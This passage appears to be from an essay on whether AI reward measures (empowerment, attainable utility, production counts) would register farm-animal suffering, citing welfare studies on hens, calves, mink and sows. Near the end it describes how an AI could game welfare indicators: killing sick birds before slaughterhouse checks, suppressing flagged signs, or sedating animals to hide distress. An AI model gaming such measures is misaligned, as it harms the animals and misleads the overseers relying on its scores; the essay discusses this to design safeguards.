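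Some researchers doubt that this behaviour shows distress. Decuypere, Hocking and colleagues (*Broiler breeder paradox*, 2006) reported on a European project whose members included staff of the breeding company Hubbard. They wrote that the project's results on behaviour did not support welfare concerns about rationing, because pecking at the surroundings seemed to be a substitute activity and not a sign of frustration. But they thought pecking at litter was probably the best indicator of how much the birds wanted to eat. They therefore agree with EFSA that the birds want food, but disagree about how bad the birds feel.

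Bruggeman, Onagbesan and colleagues (2005), in *Feed Allowance—Genotype Interactions in Broiler Breeder Hens*, measured how rationing affects survival and laying. They raised standard hens and an experimental dwarf type, with about 70 birds in each of the groups below. All the birds ate feed diluted with wheat bran.

| Hens | Feeding | Deaths by week 53 | Eggs per 100 hens per day, first 24 weeks of laying |
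|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | As much as they wanted | 45.7% | 47.2 |
| Standard | Rationed from week 6 to week 15 | 35.7% | 57.9 |
| Standard | Rationed from week 2 onwards | 12.8% | 72.4 |
| Dwarf | As much as they wanted | 2.8% | 66.4 |
| Dwarf | Rationed from week 6 to week 15 | 1.4% | 77.4 |
| Dwarf | Rationed from week 2 onwards | 2.8% | 69.9 |

Hot weather accounts for much of the difference in deaths. Of the 32 deaths among freely fed standard hens, 20 occurred during a hot spell between weeks 26 and 31, compared with 3 of the 9 in the group rationed throughout. The remaining deaths, 12 and 6, are too few to give a reliable estimate for a cool shed. The difference in laying arises because, as *Identification of novel candidate genes for follicle selection* explains, too many egg follicles develop at once in freely fed breeders, so hens release several yolks together. Many of these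 yolks are lost inside the body or end up in defective eggs.

We can put the figures for standard hens into the survival formula, assuming a constant risk of death and γ = 0.99 per day. With a reward of 1 for each day alive, attainable utility is 86 for a freely fed hen and 96 for a hen rationed throughout. With a reward of 1 for each egg, the values for laying hens are 41 and 70. A longer horizon widens both gaps. A penalty on losses in either value would therefore apply to an AI that let rationed hens eat their fill, but not to one that put freely fed hens on rations.

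The harm can still register through the hen's options. If the model's sensor reads whether the hen is eating, a hen beside a full trough has 1 bit of empowerment and a hen beside an empty one has none. A reward function for food eaten would also register the rationing. But both would give the same figures whether or not the hen was hungry. A measure of where the hen can go might score rationed hens higher, because they are lighter and less likely to go lame.

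Slightly larger rations seem to help both the birds and production. EFSA cites experiments in which birds fed enough to grow 10% faster than usual were less motivated to feed and produced better, and it recommends giving at least 10% more feed than the breeding companies' guidelines. An AI maximizing egg production might therefore feed the hens a little more but still leave them hungry.

EFSA's main recommendation is to use slower-growing breeds, which need less rationing. The dwarf hens show why this could work. In the experiment above, free feeding reduced their laying only slightly and made no difference to their death rate. In a second experiment by Bruggeman and colleagues, 91% of freely fed dwarf hens survived to 40 weeks, compared with 99% of rationed ones, but the gap was about twice as large for standard hens, at 81.5% and 97.5%. A penalty that tracks each hen can only be used to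 compare ways of feeding existing hens, not to assess a change of breed, because the new hens would be different individuals.

### Calves after disbudding

Dairy farmers commonly disbud calves, destroying the buds that would grow into horns, often with a hot iron. Researchers have used a judgement-bias test to find out how calves feel afterwards. They teach an animal that one signal means a reward and another means a punishment, then show it signals in between. If the animal treats these ambiguous signals as signs of punishment more often than before, it is probably in a worse mood. Anxious or depressed people similarly tend to expect worse outcomes.

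*Pain and Pessimism* reports such a test with coloured screens. For at least 22 hours after hot-iron disbudding, calves were less likely to approach the ambiguous colours. The change was largest for the halfway colour and the one closest to the punished colour. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the calves had become more likely to expect something bad.

A calf might also ignore an ambiguous signal because earlier tests have taught it that nothing follows. The test in *Pain-Induced Pessimism and Anhedonia* reduces this problem by giving each location its own probability of reward and punishment. Six hours after disbudding, calves were slower to touch the highly rewarded locations. They may have expected less reward or enjoyed it less, a loss of pleasure called anhedonia. At 70 hours they approached the punished location faster than before disbudding. They could have been relieved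 that the pain had gone, or keener on the task after a two-day break from it. *Pessimistic dairy calves are more vulnerable to pain-induced anhedonia* reports signs of anhedonia lasting for days, especially in calves that were already pessimistic.

Researchers have also used conditioned place aversion, in which an animal has different experiences in two pens, then moves freely between them. In *Calf aversion to hot-iron disbudding*, calves spent six hours in one pen during and after disbudding, and had a control procedure in another. After a single session, they avoided the disbudding pen. The test shows that something in those six hours was unpleasant, but not whether it was the burning, the handling or the pain that followed.

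Pain relief may wear off before the pain does. In *Calves disbudded with local nerve block and analgesic show conditioned place aversion*, Ledger, Ede and colleagues (2026) gave calves both a nerve block and a painkiller, a combination they describe as one of the gold standards. The calves showed no place aversion in the hours after disbudding, but they did two days later.

Suppose an AI managing a dairy farm decides whether to pay for pain relief when calves have their horns removed. Empowerment might register the loss of the horns, because a cow without them has one less way to affect other cattle, but that loss is the same with or without pain relief. Once it has recovered, the calf can also reach the same places and food in either case. The tests ran for hours or days and could not detect a small effect on lifespan or breeding, but a few days of pain seem unlikely to have a large one.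 The extra pain would then add nothing to the penalty at any horizon, like the pony's wire brush. A measure based on what calves actually do could register their reluctance to approach the screens, but only while it lasted.

### Hens with broken keels

The keel is the ridge of a bird's breastbone where the flight muscles attach. *Behavioral Differences of Laying Hens with Fractured Keel Bones within Furnished Cages* gives keel fracture rates of 5% to more than 85% among laying hens, with the lowest rates typically in conventional cages. A reward function that scored hens on unbroken bones could therefore favour cages, as the sum of bits did when the cages held enough hens.

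Nasr, Nicol and Murrell (2012), in *Do Laying Hens with Keel Bone Fractures Experience Pain?*, asked whether hens with fractures move less because the injury impairs flight mechanically or because it hurts. They gave the hens butorphanol, an opioid painkiller, and those with fractures then came down from their perches sooner. If the drug affected only pain, these hens were already able to come down that soon without it. The usual empowerment formula would then leave out the part of the lost mobility that the drug restored, unless the modeller treated pain as part of the hen's body.

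*Fear, anxiety, and production in laying hens with healed keel bone fractures* describes a later experiment that used conditioned place preference, which works like place aversion but pairs one of the places with something that may be pleasant. Hens with recently healed fractures preferred the place where they had received an opioid, while uninjured hens did not. Opioids can be pleasant in themselves, but if only injured animals prefer the drug, it is probably relieving something.

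The same article describes less consistent results for other painkillers. The anti-inflammatory drugs meloxicam and carprofen did not help injured hens come down sooner. Paracetamol changed the hens' behaviour only if the fracture still had a visible gap. Many of the hens in these studies were at an age when fractures are most common, so some "healed" hens may have had unhealed or new fractures. The evidence of pain is therefore stronger for recent fractures than for old ones.

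Researchers can also offer animals feed with and without a painkiller, and see whether injured animals eat more of the drugged feed than healthy ones do. In one test, lame broilers chose feed containing carprofen, an anti-inflammatory drug. The birds have to learn which feed brings relief, which may be difficult if the drug acts slowly. A preference for the drug may not mean that it relieves pain. *Thermal Nociceptive Threshold Testing Detects Altered Sensory Processing in Broiler Chickens* points out that anti-inflammatory drugs might help lame birds move just by reducing inflammation. *Subcutaneous and orally self-administered high-dose carprofen shows favorable pharmacokinetic and tolerability profiles*, a study of mice, also found that carprofen itself had some effect on the behaviour researchers use to judge pain.

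A hen's lifespan and breeding would show little about whether her keel is fractured. Farmers usually kill a whole laying flock at a set age, and commercial hens normally live without cockerels, so none of their eggs hatch. Rewarding the AI for each egg would measure the farmer's output. A hen that laid fewer eggs because of a fracture would not necessarily be worse off than one in equal pain that laid as many as before.

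### Bored mink

Mink on fur farms live in small wire cages. In *Environmental Enrichment Reduces Signs of Boredom in Caged Mink*, Meagher and Mason (2012) tested whether bare cages made mink bored, apathetic or depressed. They reasoned that a bored animal should show more interest in everything, an apathetic animal should show less interest in everything, and an animal that had lost the capacity for pleasure should show less interest only in rewarding things. They presented 29 mink with ten stimuli, including unpleasant ones such as puffs of air, rewarding ones that prompted a chase, and neutral ones such as candles.

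The 16 mink from bare cages made contact with all types of stimulus faster than the 13 from enriched cages, and spent longer looking at or touching them, as would be expected if they were bored. A simple appetite for rewards does not easily explain this, because they were also quicker to approach unpleasant things. But the test measures interest, so it does not show how unpleasant the mink found their boredom.

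Empowerment can register a bare cage because the mink has fewer places to go. In the breeding experiment reported in *Environmentally Enriched Male Mink Gain More Copulations than Stereotypic, Barren-Reared Competitors*, a bare cage measured 61 by 76 centimetres. An enriched cage also had ramps, a tunnel and a second compartment twice that size. The second compartment alone triples the floor space, which adds log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits if the model divides the floor into equal squares and its time horizon is long enough for the mink to reach them all. But this gain would be the same on the mink's first day in the cage and its five-hundredth, even if the mink had lost interest in the tunnel by then.

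According to that paper's title, bare cages also put males at a disadvantage in breeding. A model that followed one male could count this as a loss. The loss might not show in the farm's total number of young, because males from bare cages were competing with males from enriched cages. If every male came from a bare cage, none would have that disadvantage.

### Sows in crates

A gestation crate holds a pregnant sow so tightly that she cannot walk or turn round, and this loss of movement is a large part of the harm. If a crated sow can only stand up or lie down, she has 1 bit of empowerment. If she could do either in any of 16 parts of a pen, she would have 32 possible outcomes, or 5 bits. An empowerment calculation that looked a few minutes ahead would show most of the difference between crate and pen.

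Counts of piglets do not clearly favor either stalls or group housing. Min, Choi and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of the Productivity of Primiparous Sows Housed in Individual Stalls*, found no difference in productivity between sows in stalls and sows in three kinds of group housing. They studied only first pregnancies, and the housing differed only from eight weeks after insemination until day 110, shortly before birth. *Stress and its influence on reproduction in pigs* describes a study in which sows in stalls weaned 39 more piglets per 100 sows mated than sows in large groups. But *How Housing Conditions Determine the Welfare of Pigs* cites research in which the piglets of group-housed sows grew faster and were less likely to die.

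Schuck-Paim and Alonso (2022), in *Productivity of mother pigs is lower, and mortality greater*, tested producers' claim that crates keep more sows alive and produce more piglets. They compared countries and found that sows died more often and produced fewer piglets where crates were still used, although those countries may differ in breeds, feed or veterinary care. An AI trained on piglet numbers could therefore favour either system, depending on which studies it used.

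Group housing has its own harms. *A 25 years experience of group-housed sows* notes that sows fight when farmers mix them, because they have to establish a new ranking in a limited space. A low-ranking sow may be afraid much of the time yet able to reach far more places than a sow in a crate. Empowerment would probably rank the group pen above the crate without registering her fear.

The table compares the five practices and injuries. "Partly visible" means that at least one of the effects could register as a loss.

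| Harm | Evidence of suffering | Effect on options | Effect on lifespan | Effect on fecundity | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationing of broiler breeders | Strong evidence of hunger from behaviour and the brain | Less access to food, but less lameness | Longer | Higher | Partly visible, but lifespan and fecundity point the wrong way |
| Disbudding calves without pain relief, compared with using it | Pessimism for at least 22 hours after disbudding; avoidance of the pen | None after recovery | Not established, probably very small | Not established, probably very small | Hidden |
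| Keel fractures in laying hens | Preference for a place paired with an opioid; mixed results for other drugs | Slower to leave perches | Not established; farmers set the age at slaughter | None, because the eggs do not hatch | Partly visible |
| Bare cages for mink | Greater interest in all kinds of stimulus | Fewer places to go | Not established | Fewer matings for males competing with enriched males | Partly visible |
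| Gestation crates for sows | Inferred largely from the confinement; some producers dispute it | Cannot walk or turn round | Disputed | Studies disagree | Visible in options at once |

### Turning welfare tests into rewards

A designer could try to capture the hidden pain of disbudding by using a welfare test as an auxiliary reward function. The test would first have to work in the species concerned. *Towards a task to assess boredom-like states in pigs* treats validating the choice of stimuli as a necessary step before building a boredom test for pigs. An object that interests a mink might frighten a pig, and the pig's reluctance to approach it could then look like apathy.

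Tests can disagree even in the same animals. In *Cold therapy and pain relief after hot-iron disbudding in dairy calves*, disbudded calves approached milk faster when drinking it brought their heads into contact with a cool pack than when the pack was at room temperature. They also kept their heads against the cool pack longer after drinking. But when 14 calves could choose between two pens, they spent 49% of their time in the one where they had received the cool pack, which shows no preference. An AI would continue providing cool packs if it relied on how fast the calves approached the milk, but would stop if it relied on which pen they chose.

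An auxiliary reward also needs a value at every step, and most of these tests cannot provide one. Researchers have to train calves before a judgement-bias test, and repeated testing can teach the animals that nothing follows an ambiguous signal. The calves avoided the disbudding pen most strongly in the first test and less in later ones, probably because they learned that they would no longer be hurt there.

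Cameras can monitor some simpler signs continuously. EFSA considers automated scoring of sore feet the most advanced of the slaughterhouse checks on broilers. But it warns that slaughterhouse checks may underestimate problems on the farm, because farmers don't send the worst-affected birds to slaughter. An AI scored only on the birds that arrived could improve its score by killing sick birds before they were sent. EFSA recommends recording deaths on the farm as well.

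False alarms create another problem in large flocks. Suppose 200 birds in a barn of 20,000 are in severe pain, and a camera flags 90% of those birds and 5% of the rest. It flags 180 birds that are in severe pain and 990 that are not. If the AI loses one point per flag, it could gain more than five times as much by preventing false alarms as by preventing pain.

Farmers already use methods that reduce the signs of a problem without solving it, and an AI might find the same ones:

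- Hungry breeders drink so much that farmers shut off their water at certain times. This prevents the excessive drinking but can make the birds thirsty as well.
- Scattering feed over the litter reduces pecking at objects, but it has not reduced other measures of hunger.
- Some North American farmers have added calcium propionate to feed to suppress appetite. Birds increasingly avoided it in comparison with a placebo, apparently because it made them feel sick.
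- Beak trimming reduces the damage that birds do to each other's feathers and skin, but the procedure is painful and can cause chronic pain.

Sedation would suppress many signs of suffering at once, because a drowsy hen doesn't pace, peck or struggle. A penalty on lost options would discourage heavy sedation, but it would also discourage anaesthesia for surgery. It would do little to discourage a drug that reduced the hen's pecking but left her able to move.

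The birds' avoidance of calcium propionate suggests that testing what animals choose could be a partial safeguard, since it can reveal that a treatment feels bad even when the treatment removes the usual signs of distress. Independent inspectors could test a random sample of animals, using methods that the AI had not been trained to satisfy. The animals would need time without drugs beforehand, since a sedated calf may not choose between two pens at all. Independence also matters because farming companies benefit from indicators that are cheap to satisfy. Coghlan and Parker warn that AI may reproduce a disregard for animals' interests, especially where industries that use animals control its development.

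An AI would find it harder to cheat if the designer used welfare tests to set fixed penalties in advance. Suppose the penalty for disbudding a calf, with or without pain relief, were one point for each hour of pain that the tests suggest. The AI could then reduce the penalty only by choosing a treatment that researchers had already shown to shorten the pain, or by not disbudding the calf. Hiding the calf's reactions would not reduce it. But the tests show more clearly that an animal feels bad than how bad it feels, so people would still have to decide how an hour of a calf's pain compares with an hour of a hen's hunger. An untested procedure would also carry no penalty unless the designer assigned a provisional one.
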